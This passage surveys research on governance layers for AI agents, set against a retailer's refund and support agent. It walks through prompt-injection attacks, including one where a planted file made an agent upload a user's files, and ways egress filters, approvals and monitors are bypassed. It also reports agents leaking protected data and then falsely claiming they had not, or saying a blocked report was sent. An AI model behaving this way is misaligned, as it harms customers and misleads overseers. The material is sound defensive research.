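Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with ordinary programming tasks. They delivered each goal in four ways: as an injected instruction, through a tool that secretly did more than advertised, through a planted script with an instruction to run it, and through code that ran during the project's tests. An agent without protection carried out 99.4% of the 340 attacks. AgentBouncer reduced this to 10.6%, and the agent completed about as many of its legitimate tasks as before. Drift, a rival defense, compares proposed tool calls with a plan, but a call to a tool that secretly deletes a file looks the same from the outside as a call to a tool that does only what is advertised.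 Drift stopped none of the attacks delivered through tools, scripts or test code.

Another rival, AgentSentinel, monitors system events and kills the process when it finds something harmful. In 24 attacks, the full damage had already occurred by the time it did so. This is the practical reason to check actions before they execute, and it applies at least as strongly to payments as to deleted files.

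AgentBouncer added an average of 47 seconds and $0.0036 to each programming task. An average task required about 28,000 decisions, of which fewer than eight went to the language model, taking 3.3 seconds each. A refund would probably require fewer language model calls, though a customer waiting in a chat would notice the delay from even one or two.

The second model is also the part that nobody can test completely, which Anderson's panel would have considered a flaw. When Joos and Pradel removed it and refused anything the standing rules didn't permit, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8% of its tasks, compared with 73% with the model in place. They accept that fixed rules may be enough for work that follows a known pattern. Issuing refunds with three tools seems to follow one, so the retailer may not need a model to judge each operation.

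Most successful attacks were steps that looked harmless on their own, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. The injected instructions also reached the second model as part of the task description. Attacks that included such an instruction succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 7% for those that didn't, though mostly where the harm was already unclear.

### Closing the other routes

A retailer can try to check every route, or it can design the system so that agents can't complete actions through unchecked routes. There are three main ways to do this, and they work best together.

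One safeguard is egress control, which allows the agent's machine to contact only the gateway. A script that tries to reach the payment service directly then fails, as the two network actions did in Toyoda and colleagues' test. SoundGate, the system in *Stop Means Stop* (2026), uses the kernel to enforce such a restriction, which covers network traffic but not files or shared memory.

An agent restricted to approved addresses can still leak data through one of them. An outside researcher reported to Anthropic that its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, could leak files through an address the company had approved. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The egress filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's service, which Cowork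 needs to function. Anthropic now regards an approved address as permission to use every function available there. It fixed the problem with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works. A retailer that approves its payment service's address could have a similar problem if an attacker also has an account with that service.

In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) measured the drawbacks of egress control and the effects of loosening it. They gave a coding agent ordinary tasks, some of which required uploading a report to an approved service. In the attacks, injected text told the agent to do something harmful, such as adding a secret to the upload. The larger of their two main experiments had 300 runs across five configurations, three of which show the tradeoff most clearly.

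| Configuration | Attack runs with harm | Legitimate runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| No network access | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| No network access, but a separate program sends approved requests | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

Without network access, every legitimate task that needed an upload failed. The separate program restored those uploads, but it also delivered secrets because it checked only the destination. Singh and Srinivasa then had the program refuse any request that contained a complete line from the file of secrets. Two attacks still succeeded because the agent sent the secret value without the name that preceded it on the line.

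A much stricter rule permitted only one fixed public message, in a few equivalent formats. In a final test of four runs, it blocked both attacks and allowed both legitimate uploads. All of these experiments used a single model and the researchers' own tasks, so the percentages won't carry over to a retailer. The same mechanism would probably still apply there, because approving a destination doesn't control what a request contains.

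### Keeping the credential behind the layer

Another way is to keep the payment key out of the agent's reach. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested this arrangement in a product from their company, Corvic. The agent's code names the service it wants to use, and a vault outside the code's environment attaches the key to requests for that service. All 16 probes had the intended result, including searches for the key in files and in the settings that programs inherit, and requests to unrelated sites. The vendor's test was small and didn't cover a compromised destination or a site that redirects the request elsewhere.

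In one of the successful probes, code that contained no key sent a request to GitHub, a service for storing software, and the vault authenticated it, as designed. If a vault does the same for the payment service, it protects the retailer's key from theft, but code on the agent's machine can still misuse the key by requesting a $3,800 refund without learning it.

Kenney and colleagues acknowledge this. On their own 25-point priority scale, the vault reduced the risk from a secret in a prompt from 25 to 4, but reduced the risk from a connection with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. They recommend a separate, deterministic check on the operation as well as the destination. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security design for healthcare in which a proxy beside each agent holds all the agent's keys and limits the destination, rate and size of requests. Those limits wouldn't distinguish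 a $38 refund from a $3,800 one either. A refund rule applies to every request that uses the key only if the component that holds the key enforces the rule or accepts requests only from a component that does.

### Enforcing at the payment service or database

A limit set in the payment service or the database works without a list of the routes an agent could take, because every refund or lookup ends there. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate credentials for reading and writing, and permissions tied to individual users instead of a shared administrator key. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent far more widely if the agent has read-only access to the database.

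For customer records, the retailer could give the agent a database account that returns only the fields needed for support and a limited number of records per day. For refunds, it could use whatever limits its payment provider offers. These controls have the broadest coverage of their own kind of action, but they use very little information about its context. Database permissions don't depend on why the agent requests a record, and read-only access still allows the agent to copy it. Each control also applies only to its own service, so a cap on card refunds doesn't limit store credit that the agent issues through another system.

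### The two versions of the support agent

None of these studies tested a retailer's refund agent, so applying them to the two versions is inference.

The three-tool agent can act only by proposing a lookup, a refund or an email. If all three tools run on servers behind the gateway, the gateway checks every call. But this arrangement is easy to break by accident. If an engineer moves the refund server onto the harness's machine to make it faster, the calls travel through a local pipe and refunds still work, but the plain gateway no longer checks them. If the refund server accepts requests only from the gateway, the same change makes refunds fail, and someone notices. The retailer should also find out whether its customer database offers records as stored documents, because reading one isn't a tool call in MCP, and a gateway that evaluates only tool calls may let it through.

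Egress control adds less for this version because the model has no tool that lets it open a connection of its choosing. It would still help if a tool server were malicious. A cap at the payment service covers functions missing from the gateway's rules, such as "adjust order". With these arrangements, the three-tool agent seems to come close to complete mediation for refunds.

The code-running version can use most of the routes in the table, so a gateway alone gives little assurance. A script could contact the payment service, use a helper program that already has access, or leave a job that runs overnight. Restrictions on outgoing traffic therefore have to cover the whole machine and continue after the session ends. The key has to be kept off the machine, behind a component that applies the refund rules. A script can then still request refunds, but each request counts toward the $500 daily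 limit.

The retailer can also avoid much of the problem by separating the code from the rest of the agent. Reconciling a batch of orders requires only the order data and a processor, so the harness could run each program in an isolated environment without a network connection or payment key, pass in the orders and read back the result. Singh and Srinivasa's agent couldn't complete half of its legitimate tasks without the network because those tasks involved uploads, but a reconciliation program would still work.

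Customer data is harder to contain in this version. Once a program has read a batch of orders, it can encode the addresses and return them to the model, which can then put the encoded text into an email. The email goes through the gateway and counts as checked, but a filter that looks for addresses may not recognize them in encoded form. The most dependable safeguard is to limit what data enters the isolated environment. If reconciliation needs only order numbers and amounts, the retailer can leave out names and addresses.

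## Experiments on approval, cancellation and timing

A governance layer can check every refund and still act at the wrong time. A manager might reject a refund after the money has been sent, or approve one for an order that changes before the agent pays. The software that pauses an agent for approval is often part of its agent framework, a library developers use to build the harness.

In *Stop Means Stop* (July 2026), the independent researcher Sajjad Khan tested six widely used frameworks against four guarantees that their controls seem to provide. The first is that while a run (one session of the agent's work) waits for approval, nothing that the approval is meant to control takes effect. The second is that a rejected action never happens. The third is that when the run resumes, each action happens only once. The fourth is that nothing more takes effect after someone cancels the run or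 it exceeds its time limit.

None of the six frameworks met all four guarantees. The tests used small fixed programs in place of a language model, so the failures come from the frameworks. In the table, "yes" means the failure occurred.

| Framework | Parallel action takes effect during the pause | Resumed run repeats an action | Action takes effect after cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | yes | yes | yes |
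| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | yes | yes | yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | yes | no | yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | yes | no | yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | yes | no | yes |
| CrewAI | no approval step before actions | not tested | yes |

### A payment during the pause

Suppose a customer complains about an order, and the agent proposes a $380 refund and a $90 store credit in the same step. The refund needs a manager's approval. The framework starts both actions together, then suspends the refund and asks the manager to approve it. While the manager is deciding, the credit goes through. The manager recognizes that the claim is fraudulent and rejects the refund, but the customer already has the $90 credit.

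All five frameworks that can pause before an action failed this way. CrewAI asks for human feedback only after the tool has run. A faster decision from the manager wouldn't help, because the parallel action finishes before the framework can receive any decision.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the retailer meant to pause. One could argue that it isn't, because nobody asked for approval of the credit. Khan points out that LangGraph's documentation describes pausing the whole workflow, but he leaves it to the frameworks' maintainers to say whether the behavior is a bug. The case is clearer if a developer expects the pause to stop everything and so puts the approval step beside the refund instead of before it.

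In Khan's test of 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that ran in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 363 actions that came after the approval on the same path did. A retailer can therefore prevent refunds from taking effect before approval by putting an approval directly in front of each one. It's harder to foresee what other actions an agent will propose alongside a refund, and those could take effect while the refund is waiting for approval.

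### How often models trigger the failure

The failure occurs only when a model proposes a consequential action together with something else. Khan wrote ten tasks and counted how often models combined the consequential action with a harmless one, such as a lookup. In the main comparison, GPT-4o did this most often, in 14% of the runs in which it proposed the consequential action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%.

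He then connected four models to a real LangGraph workflow with the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on the other. On three tasks that tended to trigger the failure, the action took effect while the workflow was paused for approval in 215 of 1,200 runs. Each model had 300 runs, and the failure occurred in 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B and 26 with Claude. It never occurred with DeepSeek's model, which never proposed the request and the action together. Whenever a model did propose both, the action went through, which the workflow's design almost guaranteed. The rates may not hold for newer models.

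On ordinary customer-service work, the models behaved more safely. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline conversations written by other researchers. The models mostly looked up information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. In 71 turns that included a consequential action, neither model combined it with a lookup. GPT-4o accounted for 52 of those turns and proposed two or more changes together in 9 of them, while Claude never did. Khan therefore calls the gap latent in everyday use, meaning that the frameworks permit the failure but the models usually avoid it.

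Those habits may not last. In τ-bench's solutions, 45 of the 115 retail tasks require at least two changes. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent consequential steps, such as releasing software and notifying a team, it proposed both together in all 500 runs.

An attacker can also cause this failure. Khan put an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket. GPT-4o proposed the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. All 121 refunds went out during the pause, so a later rejection could not stop them.

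### Paying twice, and paying after a stop

A resumed run can repeat a payment. Suppose one step in the workflow refunds $38 for a kettle and then asks a manager to approve a $150 voucher. When the manager approves it 20 minutes later, both versions of LangGraph restart the step from the beginning, so the customer receives another $38. LangGraph's documentation mentions this behavior. Three of the other frameworks save completed work and don't repeat it.

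The general remedy is to make operations idempotent, which means that performing one several times has the same effect as performing it once. Marking a case as "refunded" is idempotent, but paying $38 isn't. To make a payment idempotent, the sender attaches the same key to every attempt at that payment, and the receiver refuses a second payment with that key or returns the first result.

If the harness generates a new key for each attempt, the receiver can't detect a repeat. If the key is the order number, the receiver will also refuse a legitimate second refund when another item on the order is broken. Using one key per claim would avoid both problems, but only if the retailer's own system assigns the claim numbers. Otherwise, an agent that can open new claims could obtain new keys.

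Keys also help when a payment service accepts a refund but its reply gets lost. Retrying might pay the customer twice, while giving up might leave them unpaid. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles this by marking an approval as used before sending the payment. If the program then crashes, the approval stays used, and the system halts dependent work until the result is confirmed. For a refund, someone may have to check the ledger to see whether the payment went through.

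Cancellation failed for at least some kinds of tool in all six frameworks. In the Python frameworks, a tool that runs on a separate thread can continue after the framework reports that the run has stopped. Timeout behavior varied more. The OpenAI framework doesn't allow a time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt, which is inconvenient but safe. CrewAI reports the timeout only after the late action has taken effect.

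Users have encountered some of these failures. Khan found 13 relevant incidents in the public issue trackers of three of the frameworks: six about repeated work, five about parallel approvals and two about cancellation. The five reports about parallel approvals described the framework mishandling several approval requests at once. That fault is closely related to an action taking effect while a person is deciding, which none of the five described. Khan treats the incidents as evidence that such failures happen outside his tests, but doesn't estimate how common they are.

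### How SoundGate works

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that must release each consequential action before it takes effect. A 22-line Python wrapper around the refund tool communicates with SoundGate. A $380 refund proceeds as follows.

1. The wrapper sends SoundGate the run's identifier, an idempotency key and a note that the refund needs approval.
2. SoundGate refuses the refund if someone has cancelled the run, if it has already released the same key in that run, or if a person has rejected it.
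3. Otherwise, SoundGate holds the refund. It would release an action that needs no approval immediately.
4. The manager's decision arrives with a code computed from a secret, so an agent without the secret can't forge an approval.
5. The wrapper contacts the payment service only if SoundGate releases the refund.

With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs produced an action during the pause. But SoundGate holds individual actions and lets the rest of the run continue, so the $90 store credit would still go out unless the retailer marked credits as needing approval too. The duplicate check also covers only one run. If a customer opens a second conversation about the same kettle, the retailer needs a different rule, such as checking the order's refund history.

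Khan formally verified a model of SoundGate's decision logic. He used one tool to search every possible order of events in a small system, which covered almost 75 million states and found no violations. He used another to prove that the central rules hold for any number of runs and keys. He also fed 12 million random operations to both the model and the actual program, and their results never differed, which is good evidence, though not proof, that the program behaves like the model. In the process, he found two defects that earlier testing had missed, including one that could have released the same action twice.

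SoundGate adds little delay. In 20 simulated retail conversations, it released all 20 legitimate changes, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds each. Saving every decision to disk first, so that a crash can't erase it, raises the typical delay to 7 to 11 milliseconds. If SoundGate becomes unavailable, the wrapper refuses the action, so an outage stops refunds until someone fixes it.

### A forgotten wrapper

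The results depend on complete mediation, meaning that every tool call passes through the governance layer. If an engineer adds a "goodwill payment" tool but forgets the wrapper, and the tool can contact the payment service directly, the arrangement fails open and the payment goes out with no sign of a problem.

When Khan added egress control, the system failed closed. A tool without a wrapper produced an error the first time it tried to reach an outside address, so an engineer would find out. The retailer would lose some time to the error, but without egress control the problem could go unnoticed and lose it money for months.

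Khan's tests under this restriction used harmless stand-ins for payments. The restriction would also stop a real refund tool from reaching the payment service, even after SoundGate had released the refund. The retailer would need a component on SoundGate's side to hold the key and send the payment.

### When the order changes after approval

Suppose an office bought ten kettles for $380 and reports that all of them arrived cracked. At 10:00 a manager approves a full refund. At 10:20 a colleague ships four replacements, so the retailer now owes only $228. At 10:30 the agent pays the approved $380, which is $152 too much. The manager made a reasonable decision, and the agent did what the manager approved.

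Security engineers call this gap "time of check to time of use". *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of it in agents built on language models, and used 66 tasks. Its three countermeasures together reduced the share of executed runs with such a gap from 12% to 8%, so most of the problem remained. *Approved Too Late* (2026) found that the share of decisions that would have changed after a fixed delay ranged from 5.3% to 48.4% across five simulated systems. None of the systems issued refunds, but the spread suggests that the age of an approval is a poor guide to whether it still holds.

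*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes saving the exact tool call while the manager decides, so that the agent can't alter the arguments. This wouldn't help with the kettles, because the saved call would still pay $380. The approval also has to refer to the state of the order. *Loop Engineering* (2026), which concerns coding agents, treats an approval as a receipt that becomes invalid when the version of the work changes, even if the request looks the same. Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to an invoice, whose approval becomes invalid if someone later blocks the supplier.

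Combining these designs gives a list of what a refund approval should be bound to.

| Bound to | What could otherwise happen |
|---|---|
| Action, order and amount | The agent uses approval for $38 to pay $380 |
| Account that receives the money | The refund goes to a different card |
| State of the order | The agent pays for kettles that the retailer has replaced |
| Expiry time | Someone uses a forgotten approval weeks later |
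| One use | A resumed run pays again |
| Approver | An unauthorized employee approves the refund |

Existing software often doesn't bind an approval to the exact action a person approved. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) examined ten systems that run agents and could measure this binding in eight. In four of those eight, the action could change after a person had approved it. SoundGate has a related limitation. Its approvals name the run and the key, so they cover the amount only if the key does, for example when the wrapper computes the key from the tool call's arguments.

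Checking the order again just before payment leaves less time for it to change, but the colleague could still ship the replacements between the check and the payment. The retailer's database should confirm the order's state and mark the $380 as committed in one indivisible step, as it would for simultaneous refunds under one budget. The colleague would then see that a refund was in progress before shipping anything.

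The retailer also has to choose which changes invalidate an approval. If every edit to the order does, adding a note about delivery times will send the refund back to the manager. Tying the approval only to the amount still owed, the payee and the account's status would avoid most of these repeat requests.

An approved action can also do more than the manager expected. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the approved change marks an invoice as paid, but an automatic rule in the database also creates a notification. Their system holds the changes in an unfinished database transaction, compares them with what the approver accepted and cancels them if they differ. In tests on twelve business tasks, it rejected all 39 combinations of a task and a deliberate fault and accepted every correct execution. This works well for a database, but a payment to an outside service usually can't wait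 in an unfinished transaction.

### How carefully people review requests

Even a perfectly bound approval depends on the manager's attention. Most of the evidence on this comes from coding agents, whose users may see dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day.

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

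Anthropic was comparing people with its own product. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Real users may do better, but they accept 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous ones users approve.

Reports of actual damage support the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed actions without review, and in 31 the request hadn't explained the consequences; some cases involved both. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from fatigue or pressure to finish rather than trust.

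One response is to ask for approval less often and choose the requests better. Some requests are easy to eliminate. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that running Claude Code in a sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%, because actions inside the sandbox no longer needed approval. The protection then depends on setting up the sandbox correctly.

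*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested which actions to send to a reviewer. Reviewing only the most severe actions added no protection, because fixed rules had already blocked the dangerous ones. Reviewing permitted actions that untrusted text might have influenced reduced successful attacks from 23.1% to 8.7%. Raising the severity threshold while still reviewing those permitted actions cut the reviewer's workload by 33% with almost no loss of protection. The experiment modeled reviewer fatigue as an adjustable number, so it provides little evidence about real people.

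A support agent reads untrusted text in every conversation, so the retailer would need a narrower trigger. The retailer could hold refunds that don't go to the original card, or refunds to customers with several recent claims.

Sending fewer approval requests probably isn't enough. Even early in a session, when fatigue could explain little, testers in Anthropic's experiment missed about five of every six dangerous commands. What the request shows must matter too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared a full activity log with a display that arranged the same evidence around the consequence of the next action. People using the second display understood more, decided faster and approved fewer unsafe actions, although the sample was too small to be sure about the approvals. If an agent requests ten $38 refunds on one kettle, a manager who sees "this brings the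 total to $380" has a much better chance of noticing the problem than one who sees "refund $38".

That display should come from the tool call and the order record, not the agent's description. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models act as approvers and sent them misleading requests. The models caught 30% of the attacks when the agent wrote the description and 98% when trusted software generated it from the action. With the software-generated descriptions, they also refused 16% of harmless requests. Human approvers may respond differently.

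An agent under an attacker's influence can also flood people with approval requests until someone gives in. Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on repeated requests in any of the seven systems where they could test for one. Their own design did limit requests, but flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver. A retailer could let one rejection close the claim, so that the agent can't send the same request to another manager.

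## Experiments on keeping customer data within permitted use

A manager can hold a refund for review before the money moves, but nobody approves each reading of customer data. The agent reads that data in almost every conversation, because it can't answer a question about an order without reading the order. So the retailer has to control which parts of a record reach the agent and where the agent may send them.

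### Leaks without an attacker

Most research on leaks assumes an attacker, but agents also give data away during ordinary work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. Three agents, built on unnamed models, carried out 12 office and customer-service tasks. Each institute built its own test system and ran every task ten times per model.

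The researchers scored correctness and safety separately, because an agent can finish a job and still leak data. Each criterion was a yes-or-no question, such as whether any email contained an access key. An agent that never reached the point of sending an email would look safe only because it did nothing, so they left a safety criterion out of the score when the agent never reached the relevant step.

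Agents met 74% to 94% of the correctness criteria and 80% to 100% of the safety criteria, depending on the model, the task set and the institute. They met every criterion in only 15% to 58% of runs. This second measure matters more for customer data, because missing one criterion can mean that a password ends up in an email.

In one task, a pushy customer whose laptop was delayed asked the agent who supplied it and at what price. The agent was not allowed to reveal either. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models met every correctness criterion but had no fully safe runs. The third model was safe in every run and scored only slightly lower on correctness.

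Another task resembled the retailer's own case. A customer asked for a refund on a headset, and her record contained internal risk flags that required a supervisor's review. In one run, the agent noted in its reasoning that it must not share the flags. It told the customer that a supervisor would be in touch, but in the same message it added an escalation note that listed the flags. It then reported that it had not revealed them.

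There was no prompt injection, so a filter for it would not have helped. The exact rates are less certain than the pattern, because a language model graded the runs, people reviewed about a tenth of them, and the two institutes got quite different results from the same tasks. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, the best model was fully correct and safe in 58% of Singapore's runs and 35% of Korea's.

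### Removing data before the agent reads it

An agent can't repeat a risk flag that it never received. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a governance layer based on this idea, which the researchers call Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement. They work for Redpanda, a data company that runs such a system in production, and they tested a simplified, publicly released version.

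The layer sits between the agent and the service that holds the data. It keeps the service's credential and processes both the request and the response.

1. The platform tells the layer which agent is calling, so the agent can't choose more generous rules for itself. A component called a connector translates the call into a named action, record type and fields.
2. The layer permits the call, denies it or holds it for an outside decision.
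3. If it permits the call, it can narrow the request, for example by adding "only this customer's orders" or capping the number of records.
4. The service runs the narrowed request and returns its records to the layer.
5. The layer drops records that the rules exclude, removes fields, masks values and searches the remaining free text for patterns such as access keys.
6. The agent receives what is left.

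The data owner's rules set the maximum access, and the rules of whoever runs a particular agent can only reduce it. The agent receives only the fields and records that both sets of rules permit, and if both set a cap, the lower one applies. Suppose the retailer's data team permits name, order and email, while the engineer who builds the support agent writes a rule permitting name, order and fraud mark. The agent gets the name and order but not the fraud mark, because the engineer can't add a field that the data team hasn't permitted.

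Millstone and colleagues prove that, once the owner's rules allow a call, adding a restriction can never give the agent more access. The proof assumes that every call passes through the layer and that the connector describes the service correctly. It doesn't cover the search for patterns in free text, which they call best effort.

Much of the work is probably in the connector. The layer can remove a field only if it has a record of that field, and most tools don't describe what they return. Millstone and colleagues cite a count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers, in which 234 tools had such a description. For the rest, someone has to write the description and keep it up to date. If a developer adds a "household notes" field to the customer database and nobody updates the connector, the rules won't cover that field.

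### One customer record, from the database to an email

Suppose Ana Ruiz writes about her cracked kettle, and the support agent looks up her record. The retailer might configure the layer as follows.

| Field | In the database | What the agent receives | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Ana Ruiz | Ana Ruiz | none |
| Order | Kettle, $38, delivered May 4 | Kettle, $38, delivered May 4 | none |
| Email | ana.ruiz@example.com | a***@example.com | masking |
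| Home address | 12 Mill Lane | nothing | field removal |
| Fraud mark | suspected | nothing | field removal |
| Note | Arrived cracked. Call 555-0142 after six. | Arrived cracked. Call [number] after six. | pattern masking |

Removing a field gives the strongest protection. This response omits the home address, so the agent can't copy it from there into an email, even if a message tells it to. Masking leaves part of the value visible, which here is enough for the agent to confirm that Ana is writing from the address on file. Pattern masking hides only text that fits a set pattern, such as a phone number in the usual format. A note that Ana is staying with her sister while she recovers from surgery matches no pattern, so it goes through unmasked.

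The agent now has to write to Ana without knowing her address. The email tool could accept the order number and look up her address itself, which would also prevent the agent from entering a stranger's address. The agent shouldn't see the fraud mark either. If marked accounts require a supervisor, the refund server can check for the mark and return "held for review". The agent can then tell Ana this without being able to reveal the mark, though she may still guess why her refund is on hold.

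The body of the email remains free text, and Millstone and colleagues state that their layer can't control what the agent writes in its final answer. In this example, the agent could still mention anything in the note that the pattern search missed. The retailer could leave the note out too, but then the agent wouldn't learn that a colleague had already confirmed the crack.

### What changed in 3,621 trials

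Millstone and colleagues tested the layer on 71 tasks in mock versions of Jira, which tracks projects, and ServiceNow, which handles IT requests. They used four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. They ran each task three times with each of 17 combinations of model and configuration, for a total of 3,621 trials. The table shows averages over the four models for agents with no data-handling rules, with six such rules in the prompt, and with the same prompt plus the layer.

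| Outcome | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules and layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the final answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful completion | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

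A trace failure means that the recorded traffic shows any of the three events in the rows below it. "Task fulfilled" means that a judging model considered the requested job done, even if the rules should have prevented it. Safe and useful completion requires the agent to finish permitted work with the expected tools, without a trace failure and without revealing a protected fact through paraphrase.

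Two support requests show how the measures diverge. In the first, Ana asks about her kettle, and the agent reads her whole record, including a fraud mark, then answers well without mentioning the mark. The agent has fulfilled the task, but the run has a trace failure and doesn't count as safe and useful. With the layer in place, the same answer succeeds on all three measures. In the second, a caller asks for a supplier's confidential prices. The task counts as fulfilled if the agent hands them over, but not if the layer stops it.

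Most of the fall from 57.6% to 0.2% therefore reflects data that reached the model but went no further. A layer that strips protected fields will do well on that measure almost by definition. For a retailer concerned only with what customers read, the relevant measure is exact disclosure, which the prompt alone cut from 27.5% to 3.7%. But data in the model's context still matters because it is available to every later tool call, and the prompt hardly reduced it.

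The drop in fulfilled tasks is partly deliberate. The rules were supposed to deny ten of the 71 tasks and hold two, and no agent with the layer fulfilled any of these. Those 12 tasks are 17% of the set, so they account for at most about 17 of the 18 percentage points lost. The layer therefore also prevented some permitted work, though perhaps not much. Only five of the tasks were supposed to pass through unchanged, far too few to estimate how often the layer would obstruct ordinary business.

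The tasks also came in 35 families of related scenarios. Millstone and colleagues compared the same tasks with and without the layer, giving each family equal weight. This gives better estimates than the gaps in the table because the larger families don't dominate the result. With the layer, trace failures were 41.2 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9), and safe and useful completion was 21.8 points higher (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2). The gain in completion was 19.1 points when a second model judged the results.

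A separate comparison with Claude Sonnet added the layer's functions one at a time. With only controls on whole records, such as denying a call or filtering the list, 46.7% of trials had no trace failures. Removing fields raised this to 69.4%, masking whole fields and restricting which fields the agent could change raised it to 88.6%, and masking patterns in free text raised it to 100%. These results suggest that controlling access to whole records is much less effective than deciding what the agent can do with each part of a record. For Ana's record, the database permissions that many companies already have are roughly equivalent to the whole-record controls.

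When Millstone and colleagues had another model review each message after Sonnet wrote it, 58.6% of trials still had a trace failure, because by then the data had reached the model and forbidden changes had taken effect. The reviewer also replaced some useful answers with refusals. Fulfillment was 58.7%, compared with 66.2% under the governance layer.

On 20 of the tasks, an attacking model rephrased its requests for up to 15 turns and caused a trace failure in 173 of 231 completed runs without the layer and 2 of 227 with it. The attacker had no information about the layer's rules and didn't probe the connectors for mistakes, so an informed attacker might do better. A fault in the imitation services, which mishandled some narrowed queries, affected 116 of the main trials, but leaving those out changed the estimated reduction only from 41.2 to 40.5 points.

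### Values that the agent worked out

In four of the 1,065 trials with the complete layer, the agent's answer contained an exact protected email address that the agent had never received. The layer had worked as designed, but the agent worked out the address from the person's name and the company's address format, sometimes while explaining why it would not disclose the address. Ana's masked address has the same weakness, because anyone who reads "Ana Ruiz" and "a***@example.com" can make a reasonable guess at the full address.

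Another run leaked information through the number of matching records. The layer hid the email field in the results, but the agent could still search on that field, and the service reported how many records matched. The agent compared the counts from several searches, which gave it some information about the hidden values. The trace measure recorded no failure because no protected value appeared anywhere. One judging model classified the run as disclosing a protected fact, while the other classified the answer as revealing only that protected data existed.

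A support agent could leak the fraud mark in the same way. If the agent is allowed to ask how many accounts in Ana's town are under suspicion, and the answer is one, someone with a little outside knowledge could identify the customer. Each query is permitted on its own, so a check that judges one execution at a time would have difficulty catching the leak, as Clarkson and Schneider's work on information flow would predict.

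The retailer could forbid searches on hidden fields, but some legitimate rules rely on such searches, for example to restrict an agent to its own region's customers. So the layer would have to distinguish conditions that the retailer's rules add from those the agent supplies. Millstone and colleagues also suggest rounding the counts, refusing to report on very small groups and limiting related queries over time. They did not test any of these measures.

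### Approving an address without approving the contents

The email to Ana has an approved recipient, but it could still contain another customer's address. Singh and Srinivasa studied this problem with the coding agent from their 300-run experiment, in which uploads failed without a network and secrets escaped once a separate program restored uploads. They had seen the same pattern in an earlier pilot of 110 runs, which also included a check on proposed tool calls.

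| Configuration | Attack runs with harm | Legitimate runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 |
| Check on proposed tool calls | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 |
| No network access | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 |
| Both, with a separate program sending approved requests | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 |
| The same, but refusing any complete line from the secrets file | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 |

Like the sending program, the check on tool calls looked only at a request's destination, so a status report passed whether or not it had a secret attached. The agent also completed its legitimate task in all 70 attack runs, including the 11 that did harm, so checking only that the report had arrived would not have revealed the harm.

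Whether customer data may be shared depends on both the data and the recipient. Ana may receive her own order details and her delivery firm may receive her address, but neither may receive the fraud mark. A list of approved recipient addresses can't express these rules.

Checking the contents can express limits on permitted use, but it has drawbacks. Matching lines from a secrets file appeared to work perfectly in the pilot but missed two disclosures in the larger experiment. Singh and Srinivasa tried three other kinds of check in smaller tests.

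A list of exact permitted messages blocked both attacks in a test of 12 runs. It also blocked both harmless uploads, because the agent's notation for a line break differed from the list's. Accepting equivalent formats solved that problem, but a single fixed message is no use for answering customers. All four times the exact list blocked a message, the agent falsely told the user that it had published the report. A support agent that behaved this way would tell Ana that her confirmation was on its way when the layer had blocked it.

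A rule that blocked all outgoing requests and shell commands once the agent had opened a sensitive file also prevented every observed disclosure. This is close to Schneider's example of an enforceable rule. As one would expect, agents completed fewer harmless runs under it, two of six compared with four of six with no controls. In two of the failures, they kept trying until they ran out of steps.

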